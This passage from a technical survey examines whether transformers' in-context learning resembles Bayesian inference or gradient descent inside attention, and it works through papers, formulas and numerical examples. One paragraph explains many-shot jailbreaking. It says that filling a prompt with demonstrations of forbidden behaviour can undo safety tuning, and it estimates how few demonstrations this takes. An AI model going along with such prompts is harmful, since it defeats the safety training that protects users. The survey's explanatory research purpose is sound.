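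To see how the predictions moved from toss to toss, they used a coin that switched from 75% to 25% heads after 50 tosses. They compared the models with a Bayesian whose memory fades. It keeps a count $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails, multiplies both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new toss, and predicts heads with probability

$$p=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating. In the long run, the latest toss makes up a share $1-\gamma$ of the evidence.

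| Model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Share of the latest toss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation from Bayes' rule to bad priors and little of it to bad updating. This is hard to reconcile with the table if the coin's bias is fixed. With $\gamma=0.5$ and a starting point of $a=b=1$, the predicted probability of heads is 47% after three heads followed by a tail, and 91% after a tail followed by three heads. Bayes' rule gives 67% in both cases. However, the coin's bias did change in this experiment, and a Bayesian who suspected a change would also discount old tosses. The fit doesn't show how quickly the models would discount them if the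 bias stayed the same.

A predictor with a fading memory nevertheless has the martingale property. Its expected prediction after one more toss is

$$\frac{\gamma a+p}{\gamma(a+b)+1}=p\,\frac{\gamma(a+b)+1}{\gamma(a+b)+1}=p.$$

A model can pass the martingale test even if its predictions depend on the order of the tosses. This dependence would show in its uncertainty about the coin's bias, which never shrinks to zero if old tosses stop affecting the predictions.

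### Averaging over orderings

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models violate exchangeability, and trace this to position encodings, the signals that mark where each token stands in the prompt. They trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. The order of the tosses made a small difference with any of four common position encodings, and none beyond rounding error without them. In the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position count at each demonstration, which reduced the variance of predictions across orderings of the demonstrations by a factor of about 21.

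Position encodings let a transformer's predictions depend on the order of the demonstrations, but they do not explain why order has so much influence. The variance across orders in Qwen2.5-7B was thousands of times larger than in the small transformers that had encodings. The difference presumably comes from pretraining on text, where order usually matters. In a task where the first demonstration had a special role, Chlon and colleagues found that restarting the position count raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

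Their main argument is that dependence on order should count only for as much as it costs in prediction. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the data come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

$$\text{average over } g \text{ of } \text{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)\;=\;\text{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0,$$

where $J$ is the price of using one arbitrary order instead of the average.

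For example, three heads and a tail can come in four orders, for which the forgetful predictor above, with $\gamma=0.5$, gives probabilities of 47%, 72%, 84% and 91% that the next flip is heads. Their average is 73%, not far from the Bayesian 67%. With a single order as input, the predictor's expected log loss is on average 0.100 nats higher than the Bayesian predictor's. Averaging its predictions over the four orders would reduce this excess to 0.011 nats, and the 0.089 nats removed is $J$.

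With 256 tosses in the prompt, using a single order of the tosses added a measured 0.020 bits of loss per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) Each prediction was mixed with 1% of a 50/50 guess to rule out extreme losses.

This reply replaces the original hypothesis with the weaker claim that the model's predictions are close enough to Bayesian ones for the loss in bits to be small. Xie and colleagues' theory treats the predictions as Bayesian for each prompt, and a user sends a prompt in only one order. By an inequality that Chlon and colleagues prove, even a loss of 0.020 bits allows predictions from two orders to differ by 17 percentage points (root mean square).

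Accurate predictions on long prompts are weak evidence of Bayesian updating, since almost any sensible method gives the same answer after 256 tosses. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared Qwen2.5 with a predictor that uses the frequency of heads so far. After four tosses, the 7-billion-parameter model's prediction, averaged over orderings of the tosses, was 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than the frequency method's was, but at 256 tosses this advantage had vanished. The four-toss result is better evidence because the frequency method would give tails zero probability after four heads in a row, and the model does not.

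The reply also concerns predictions about data that the model did not generate. In the martingale test, the model's errors enter the data it uses for later predictions, so a small loss per prediction does not guarantee that it will pass.

Removing the dependence on order does not necessarily restore the martingale property. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, trained small transformers to choose between options with unknown average rewards, given a record of past choices and rewards. In theory, with enough data and capacity, such a network behaves like a Bayesian that samples from its posterior. The trained networks failed nearly every test. Even after Chen and colleagues removed the position encodings and made two other changes so that order could not affect the output, the networks failed every martingale test. They also changed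 their choices when the rewards were swapped for others that Bayes' rule treats as equivalent. But with 5,000 samples per test, even slight deviations count as failures, and some of the original networks chose about as well as a standard Bayesian method. These were not language models, but the result makes it less likely that position encodings alone explain violations of the martingale property.

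### Tasks with a known posterior

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small networks on tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior. In one task, each sequence randomly assigns every number from 1 to 20 a different partner from the same range and reveals the pairs one by one. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings, far too many to memorise. After 16 pairs, four partners remain for the next number, and Bayes' rule gives each a probability of 1/4. The *entropy* of this prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

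A transformer with 2.7 million parameters made predictions whose entropy was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average. In another task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model whose probability tables were encoded at the start, and the network had to track the hidden state. The average entropy error was 0.000075 bits, rising to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long as those in training. Different predictions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact answer, which was below 0.001 nats in both tasks.

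MLPs with the same number of parameters were wrong by 1.85 bits on the pairings and 0.40 bits on the hidden Markov models. They received the whole sequence as input, so they had the information they needed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that MLPs, without attention, have no mechanism for selecting information by its content.

The comparison also included other architectures, such as Mamba, a recurrent network whose updates depend on its input. A third task was to recall the partner of a given cue from a list.

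| Network | Pairings, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

The transformer in this table was about 650 times less accurate on hidden Markov models than the one tuned for that task, although the two were almost the same size. Near-exact inference evidently depends on the details of the setup. The LSTM failed, although an LSTM beat the transformers on Xie and colleagues' GINC data. GINC had only five transition tables, which a network could store in its weights, whereas every sequence here had a new one.

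These experiments show that a transformer can represent a Bayesian calculation and that training can find it. But the transformers were trained only on such tasks and tested on sequences from the same family. The pairing task also needs only a simple form of Bayes' rule, in which the model rules out the partners already used and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. Pretraining on text instead rewards good prediction across a huge mix of documents, in which long runs of coin tosses must be very rare. GPT-4's failure on a coin-toss test is therefore compatible with a tiny specialised transformer coming within a thousandth of a bit of the right answer.

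### A formula for the learning curve

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a Bayesian model helps to explain even a system that follows Bayes' rule only roughly, because the system's departures from the model are clues to the algorithm it actually uses.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' rule in this spirit, to predict how performance improves with the number of demonstrations $n$. In the simplest case there is a right task with prior probability $\rho^+$, which gives the correct answer a probability of $P^+$, and a wrong task with $\rho^-$ and $P^-$. If $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the right task, the expected probability of the correct answer is

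$$p(n)=w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)\,P^-,\qquad \frac{w_n}{1-w_n}=\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}.$$

The new factor $K$, which they call efficiency, allows a demonstration to count for more or less than one Bayesian update. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and $P^+$ four times $P^-$, as in the earlier numerical example, raising the posterior to 91% takes five demonstrations if $K=1$ and ten if $K=0.5$.

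On transformers trained on GINC, the Bayesian formula fitted complete learning curves about as well as three rival formulas without a Bayesian basis (relative errors of 2.7–2.8% for all four), so a good fit is not evidence for Bayes' rule in particular. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian one predicted the rest better, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the best rival. The fitted priors were roughly equal across GINC's five tasks, as they should be, and longer demonstrations had a higher $K$. The formula depends only on the number of demonstrations, so it cannot capture any effect of their order.

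They also fitted it to language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuning had lowered the model's prior for harmful behaviour but not its ability to pick up that behaviour from demonstrations. This would help to explain *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour. In the example above, each demonstration multiplies the odds by four, so four more demonstrations would undo training that made the behaviour a hundred times less likely.

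### Bayesian choices and Bayesian beliefs

A model might give the answers that Bayes' rule requires without computing anything like a posterior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside Gemma-2 9B to check whether it computes one. In each of the task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden but fixed, so an ideal assistant can infer them by Bayes' rule.

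The researchers compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the user's true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original was close to the chance level of 33%. The ideal assistant's recommendations were better training data, even though some were wrong, because they depended only on the evidence so far, whereas the user's choices depended on preferences that nobody could know in the early rounds.

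Tsvilodub and colleagues examined what the models represented by training linear probes, simple predictors that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. The probes could decode probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned versions, more accurately in the Bayes-trained one.

A network can contain information it does not use, so the researchers also altered the activations to match those for a different preference. They then scored how often the recommendation changed when Bayes' rule required it to and stayed the same when it did not. The Bayes-trained version scored 77% and the choice-trained version 52%, where chance is 50%. Altering the activations for a single token at a single layer had no effect, so the information seems to be spread over many positions.

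Finally, they used the decoded probabilities to calculate the best recommendation exactly. This raised the Bayes-trained version's agreement with the ideal assistant only from 84% to 86%, so its remaining errors came mostly from inaccurate probabilities. The choice-trained version's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which shows that it held useful information about the user that it did not fully use in its recommendations. Tests of behaviour alone would have missed this.

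## Learning a linear function by gradient descent inside attention

Bayes' rule determines the best answer to a prompt, but not how a network could compute it. Other researchers study one possible method, in which a transformer fits a rule to the demonstrations by gradient descent within a forward pass, keeping the rule's parameters in its activations. They have worked this idea out in most detail for linear functions.

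### The regression test problem

Most of this work uses a problem that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues posed in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). For each prompt, they drew a vector $w$ of 20 weights and a series of inputs $x_i$, each with 20 coordinates, all from a standard normal distribution. The label of an input is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The model receives the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ and a query $x_q$, and should output $w \cdot x_q$. The prompt contains no words, only vectors of numbers. Because $w$ is new each time, the model has to work it out from the example pairs.

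They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on such prompts. They divided its squared error by 20, so a model that always predicts 0 has an expected error of 1. Least squares is the natural baseline. Since the labels contain no noise, 20 demonstrations determine the 20 weights, and the error of least squares drops to zero. With fewer demonstrations, many weight vectors fit, and least squares chooses the shortest one. This gives the lowest expected error possible on these prompts, which is 0.5 with 10 demonstrations.

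The transformer stayed close to least squares at every prompt length. Its error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40. Recalling a stored weight vector cannot explain errors this low, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt.

Garg and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, which estimates $w$ by the average of $y_i x_i$ and is the same as a single step of gradient descent. For inputs like these, the estimate is correct on average but noisy, with an expected error of $21/k$, or 0.525 with 40 demonstrations.

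### One attention layer as one gradient step

The squared error of a linear rule $w$ on the demonstrations is

$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2.$$

A gradient step moves $w$ in the direction that reduces this error fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\, x_i.$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the first step gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

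$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q).$$

Each demonstration contributes its label to the prediction, weighted by the dot product of its input with the query's. Linear attention computes sums of this form, $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used this to construct weights for a linear-attention layer that performs the gradient step. They store each demonstration as one vector $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query as $(x_q, 0)$, with zero in place of the missing label. The key and query matrices keep only the input and the value matrix keeps only the label, so $k_i = x_i$, $q = x_q$ and $v_i = y_i$. The output matrix multiplies the sum by $\eta$.

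Suppose the demonstrations are $(1,0) \to 1$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, which fit the weights $(1,2)$, and the query is $(0,1)$. The right answer is 2. With $\eta = 1/3$, the first gradient step gives

$$w_1 = \tfrac13\big[\,1\cdot(1,0) + 3\cdot(1,1)\,\big] = (1.33,\ 1),$$

which predicts 1 for the query. The attention layer never writes down $w_1$. It takes the dot products of the query with the two inputs, which are 0 and 1, and computes $\tfrac13(1 \times 0 + 3 \times 1) = 1$.

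A second step needs the errors that remain after the first, $y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i$. The construction computes them by subtracting the current update from the label slot at every position. Each demonstration's slot then holds its remaining error, and the query's slot holds the negative of the prediction, so the final readout flips its sign.

| | Slot of (1,0) | Slot of (1,1) | Slot of the query | Prediction |
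|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | −0.44 | 0.33 | −1.22 | 1.22 |

The prediction approaches 2 with more layers, but it takes 34 steps to come within 0.01. Stacking layers also requires every demonstration to attend to all the others, including later ones, which the attention in GPT-style models does not allow. A single step works with this kind of attention because the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration.

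Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. After they corrected for a scale factor that does not affect the output, the trained weight matrices were close to the hand-built ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, the losses of the trained layer and a gradient step rose together. These results are much better evidence that the layer learned gradient descent than matching predictions on familiar prompts would be.

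In ordinary text, an input and its label occupy different positions, so a model would first have to bring them together. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on prompts with inputs and labels at separate positions. Its performance matched that of one gradient step rather than two. Just before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next token, which is consistent with the layer starting to copy labels next to their inputs. Training worked only when the first layer used softmax. The researchers conjecture that in-context learning in language models arises in a similar way, but these experiments involve only small networks trained on regression.

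### What training finds in a single layer

A plain gradient step does badly if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If their covariance matrix is $\Lambda$, one step with learning rate $1/n$ on $n$ demonstrations estimates roughly $\Lambda w$ instead of $w$. The standard remedy is to multiply the gradient by a matrix, called a *preconditioner*, that undoes the distortion. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that this is the best a single linear-attention layer can do on prompts with $n$ demonstrations and Gaussian inputs. At the minimum of the training loss, the layer answers

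$$\hat y = x_q^{\top}\, \Gamma^{-1}\, \frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{n}\, I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is the sum of the input variances. With many demonstrations $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$. With few, the extra terms make the layer's answers smaller.

The reason is easiest to see when all $d$ coordinates are independent with variance 1. The layer then multiplies the average of $y_i x_i$ by a single number $c$, and its expected error, scaled as before, is

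$$(1-c)^2 + c^2\,\frac{d+1}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from answers that are too small, and the second is the error from noise in the average. Their sum is smallest when $c = 1/(1 + (d+1)/n)$. For 40 demonstrations and 20 dimensions, this gives $c = 0.66$ and an error of 0.34.

| Method, 40 demonstrations, 20 dimensions | Error |
|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 1 |
| One plain gradient step ($c=1$) | 0.525 |
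| Best single linear-attention layer | 0.34 |
| 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues | 0.0006 |
| Least squares | 0 |

So one gradient step describes a one-layer model well, but it cannot be what the 12-layer transformer does. Even after training on very long prompts, a single layer would need about 2,100 demonstrations to reach an error of 0.01 in 20 dimensions, whereas least squares needs 20.

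The loss is not convex in the layer's weights, because the layer's answer depends on a product of two weight matrices, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck before reaching the global minimum. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that it reaches the global minimum if training takes infinitesimally small steps on an unlimited supply of prompts and starts from small weights of a particular form. Ahn and colleagues independently found the same minimum.

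The trained layer keeps the preconditioner that suits its training prompts, even on longer prompts. If the training prompts have $N$ demonstrations and the test prompt has $M$, the error scales roughly as $1/M + 1/N^2$, and the second term does not shrink as $M$ grows. For example, a layer trained with 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions still multiplies by 0.66 when given a million demonstrations, so its error levels off at 0.12.

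The formula also shows which unfamiliar prompts the layer can handle. It still works for new weights $w$ of any size. If the labels do not come from a linear function, the layer approaches the best linear approximation as the prompt gets longer. But it makes errors when the distribution of the inputs changes. Doubling every input multiplies the covariance by four, so a layer with long training and test prompts gives answers about four times too large, whereas least squares would still be right. Zhang and colleagues proved that the layer remains sensitive to such changes even if the input distribution varies between training prompts. In their experiments, large transformers with softmax attention handled these changes better, especially after training on varied inputs.

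In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) follow the whole course of training on a finite set of prompts. They simplify the layer further by fixing its value matrix, which makes the answer linear in the remaining weights and the training loss quadratic. An exact formula then gives the weights at every moment. The weights approach their final values exponentially, quickly in directions where the training prompts provide a lot of information and slowly elsewhere. With too few training tasks, the loss on new tasks can rise while the training loss falls.

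### Deeper models and second-order methods

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on regression with eight-dimensional inputs and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. One-layer models were nearest to a single gradient step, though the match was not close. Models with two to four layers were nearest to *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Models with eight or more layers matched least squares. With fewer demonstrations than dimensions, many solutions are possible, and their best model used the same one as least squares.

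They then looked inside a model trained on four-dimensional inputs for quantities that a learning algorithm would need. Gradient descent and ridge regression both use the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ to estimate $w$. Probes could recover the sum from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12, in the expected order. The probes had to be nonlinear, although a linear probe could read these quantities in the hand-built constructions. Probes did much worse on a control model whose weight vector was always the same, so models seem to compute these quantities only when they have to infer the weights. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they did not test whether altering the quantities changed the model's answers.

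Even without softmax, deeper models do better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear-attention networks with several layers had lower losses than the same number of gradient steps. They could reproduce the results by letting each layer change the inputs as well as the label slots:

$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_i, \qquad S = \sum_j x_j x_j^{\top}.$$

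This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most. Gradient descent converges more slowly when the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, is larger. In the example with two demonstrations, one such change with $\gamma = 0.2$ lowers it from 6.9 to 1.8. Von Oswald and colleagues call the method GD++. It matched the trained two-layer and five-layer models almost perfectly.

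Ahn and colleagues proved that, for networks of any depth, GD++ corresponds to a *critical point* of the training loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss need not be at a minimum. For two layers they identified the minimum, but only among weights of a restricted form. In an experiment with three layers, training led to weights with the predicted structure and a loss close to zero. There is no proof that training deeper networks must produce weights with this structure.

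*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a twelve-layer softmax transformer improves even faster. Fu, Chen and colleagues trained a new readout for each layer of a transformer like the one Garg and colleagues used, to get a prediction from every layer. They then looked for the number of steps at which a standard algorithm's errors were most similar to those of each layer's predictions.

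The best fit was with *iterative Newton's method*, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

Multiplying out shows that $I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2$, so each iteration squares the remaining error. A gradient step only multiplies it by $I - \eta S$ once more. If Newton's method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, its first estimate is one gradient step, and $k$ iterations give the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps. For the example above:

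| Newton iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps with the same result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Prediction (right answer: 2) | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.66 | 1.89 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

(Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$ instead, but each iteration squares the error in the same way.)

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The difference was clearest on inputs with a condition number of 100, where gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier inputs. A fixed preconditioner could not have helped, because the directions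 of high variance changed from prompt to prompt.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer runs a *second-order method*, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They do not claim that it is Newton's method specifically, since BFGS, another second-order method, fitted in much the same way. They also mention later work by Vladymyrov and others, in which a variant of gradient descent reached second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. The disagreement is therefore partly about names, because although the evidence rules out plain gradient descent in each layer for these transformers, an algorithm that also transforms its inputs, as GD++ does, is not so different from what Fu and colleagues observed.

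### Why ridge regression is also Bayesian inference

Suppose the weights $w$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate, and each label contains normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\|w\|^2\Big).$$

Ridge regression chooses the $w$ that minimises

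$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

With $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the exponent is this same expression multiplied by $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, so the ridge solution is the peak of the posterior. The posterior is a normal distribution, whose peak is also its mean, and the mean gives the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. In a formula,

$$\hat w = (S + \lambda I)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

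As the noise goes to zero, this becomes the least-squares solution that Garg and colleagues used for comparison.

In the example with two demonstrations and $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives $\hat w = (1,1)$. Ridge regression and one gradient step both predict 1 for the query $(0,1)$, but they differ on $(1,0)$, where ridge regression predicts 1 and the gradient step predicts 1.33. But an optimiser that has fully minimised the ridge objective and a Bayesian who reports the posterior mean compute the same function of the prompt, so no query can distinguish them.

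Akyürek and colleagues tested how well transformers match this function by varying the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the weight variance $\tau^2$ in the training prompts. For every combination, the ridge penalty that best described the trained model was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This confirms that the model gives the Bayesian answer, but is equally good evidence that the model runs an optimiser with the right penalty.

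The Bayesian account of which answer a well-trained model gives is compatible with the gradient-descent account of how it might compute that answer, since a transformer could reach the posterior mean by taking optimisation steps. The two accounts lead to different predictions when the model falls short of the posterior mean. A one-layer model is too shallow to compute it, and its errors are those of a single preconditioned gradient step. For example, doubling the inputs makes its answers four times too large, which would not happen under Bayes' rule with a prior over $w$.

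Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on functions in which only three of the 20 weights were nonzero. It beat least squares and came close to Lasso, a method designed for such cases. A Bayesian whose prior matched these functions would also beat least squares. Gradient descent on the plain squared error would not, so an account based on optimisation has to add that training determines what the model optimises. That is plausible, but it makes the account less specific than the claim that transformers run gradient descent.

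### Softmax attention and classification

Most of the theorems simplify the transformer, while the experiments with complete transformers show only what the models do.

| Result | Attention | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformers match least squares (Garg and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues) | Softmax | Gaussian |
| One layer can take one gradient step (von Oswald and colleagues) | Linear | Any |
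| A trained layer has nearly those weights (von Oswald and colleagues) | Linear | Uniform |
| The one-layer minimum is a preconditioned step (Ahn and colleagues) | Linear | Gaussian |
| Training reaches that minimum (Zhang and colleagues) | Linear | Gaussian |
| Layers progress like a second-order method (Fu and colleagues) | Softmax | Gaussian |
| $k+8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations (Fu and colleagues) | ReLU instead of softmax | Any |

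(ReLU replaces negative scores with zero.)

Language models use softmax attention, and they choose among tokens instead of predicting a number. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the construction to both. For a task with several classes, one gradient step from zero gives each class a logit proportional to the sum of $x_i \cdot x_q$ over the demonstrations of that class. The dot product measures how similar two inputs are, and other measures of similarity, called *kernels*, can take its place. A common one is

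$$k(x, x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

in which $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If all inputs have length 1, then $\|x-x'\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot x'$, and the kernel equals a constant times $e^{x \cdot x'/\sigma^2}$. This is the exponential that softmax attention computes before it divides by the total.

Dragutinović and colleagues treat the division as part of the learning rate, so the rate varies with the prompt and is lower when many demonstrations lie close to the query. They trained one-layer networks to classify points on a sphere and found that softmax attention behaved like this kind of gradient step. It did better than linear attention on the harder versions of the task, and both the kernel and the variable learning rate contributed to the improvement.

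It is debatable whether this still counts as gradient descent, because an ordinary learning algorithm fits its rule before it sees the query, whereas this learning rate depends on the query. The same formula describes *kernel smoothing*, a much older method that averages the labels of nearby examples. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single attention layer can be read either way. They consider the smoothing interpretation limited because it covers only one layer, while a deeper network can keep correcting the remaining errors.

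In *In-context classification*, Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026) calculated how accurate a linear-attention layer becomes when the labels are random. An input $x$ has label 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta w \cdot x})$, where $w$ has length 1 and a larger $\beta$ makes the labels more reliable. The right logit for the query is $\beta G$, with $G = w \cdot x_q$. In high dimensions the trained layer outputs

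$$R = a_1 C_\beta\, G + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise variance} = \frac{a_2}{2\alpha} + (a_2 - a_1^2)\,C_\beta^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of demonstrations per input dimension, $C_\beta$ measures how much the labels reveal about $w$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ summarise the trained weights. The layer is well calibrated if $a_1 C_\beta = \beta$. The first part of the noise comes from having few demonstrations in the prompt, and the second from having few training prompts, which leaves the layer more sensitive to some directions than to others. A longer prompt does not reduce the second part.

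The number of training prompts has to grow with the square of the input dimension $d$. Without a penalty on large weights, the training loss has no minimum if there are too few prompts. The threshold is about $2d^2$ prompts if the labels are pure noise, and higher if they carry information.

Averaging is also an inefficient way to use random labels. For $\beta = 1$, $C_\beta$ is 0.207, so a calibrated layer with unlimited training data has $a_1 = 4.84$. With four demonstrations per dimension, the noise in its logit has a standard deviation of 1.7, while the correct logit has a standard deviation of 1. Even with 100 demonstrations per dimension, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.34.

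## Describing a prompt as a change to the model's weights

In the regression models, gradient descent adjusts a small linear rule that exists only in the activations. Dai and colleagues made a bolder claim about pretrained language models: demonstrations act like fine-tuning of the model itself. They started from the identity for linear attention, in which the demonstrations act as an extra weight matrix. If $x'_i$ are the vectors at the demonstration tokens, this matrix is

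$$\Delta W = \sum_i W_V x'_i\,(W_K x'_i)^{\top}.$$

A gradient step on a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ adds $\sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}$, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$ times the learning rate. The two sums have the same form if the values $W_V x'_i$ replace the error signals, so Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients". But unlike an error signal, which measures how wrong an output was, a value is just a linear function of the vector at a token. The claim that values behave like error signals therefore needs experimental evidence, because it doesn't follow from the algebra.

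### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations. To keep fine-tuning close to in-context learning, they trained only the key and value matrices, on the same demonstrations in the same order, with one training step per demonstration. The smaller model's average accuracy was 55% without demonstrations, 64% after fine-tuning and over 75% with the demonstrations in the prompt.

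The paper reports three similarities between prompting and fine-tuning. The prompt corrected 86% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. The changes that the two methods made to the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular), while random changes scored about 0. The prompted model's attention weights were more similar to those of the fine-tuned model (0.44 and 0.43) than to those of the original (0.34 and 0.36).

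The first result is weak evidence because the prompted model answered most questions correctly anyway. On the film-review dataset SST2, prompting the smaller model corrected 92% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected, but the prompted model also answered 93% of all the questions correctly.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the second. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to a standard length before they calculated the changes. Suppose the original output $z$ has length 1, and the prompt and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each of length $\sqrt3$. In high dimensions all three vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the true similarity of the changes is 0. Both new outputs have length 2, and after rescaling the changes are

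$$\frac{z+r}{2} - z = \frac{r-z}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z+r'}{2} - z = \frac{r'-z}{2}.$$

Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 0.25, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported for real prompts. Without the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The attention-weight measure compared the weights themselves instead of the changes in them, so the weights that the model started with could dominate the score. Deutch and colleagues corrected this too, and then added a control that was missing from the original study, a network with random weights. These are the corrected similarities for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaged over five of the datasets:

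| Network | Changes in attention outputs | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained, except for embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

An untrained network cannot learn in context, so the similarity in attention outputs does not come from a learning procedure acquired in pretraining. The second column is weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues' account, because the trained network scored higher on average, although the untrained one scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

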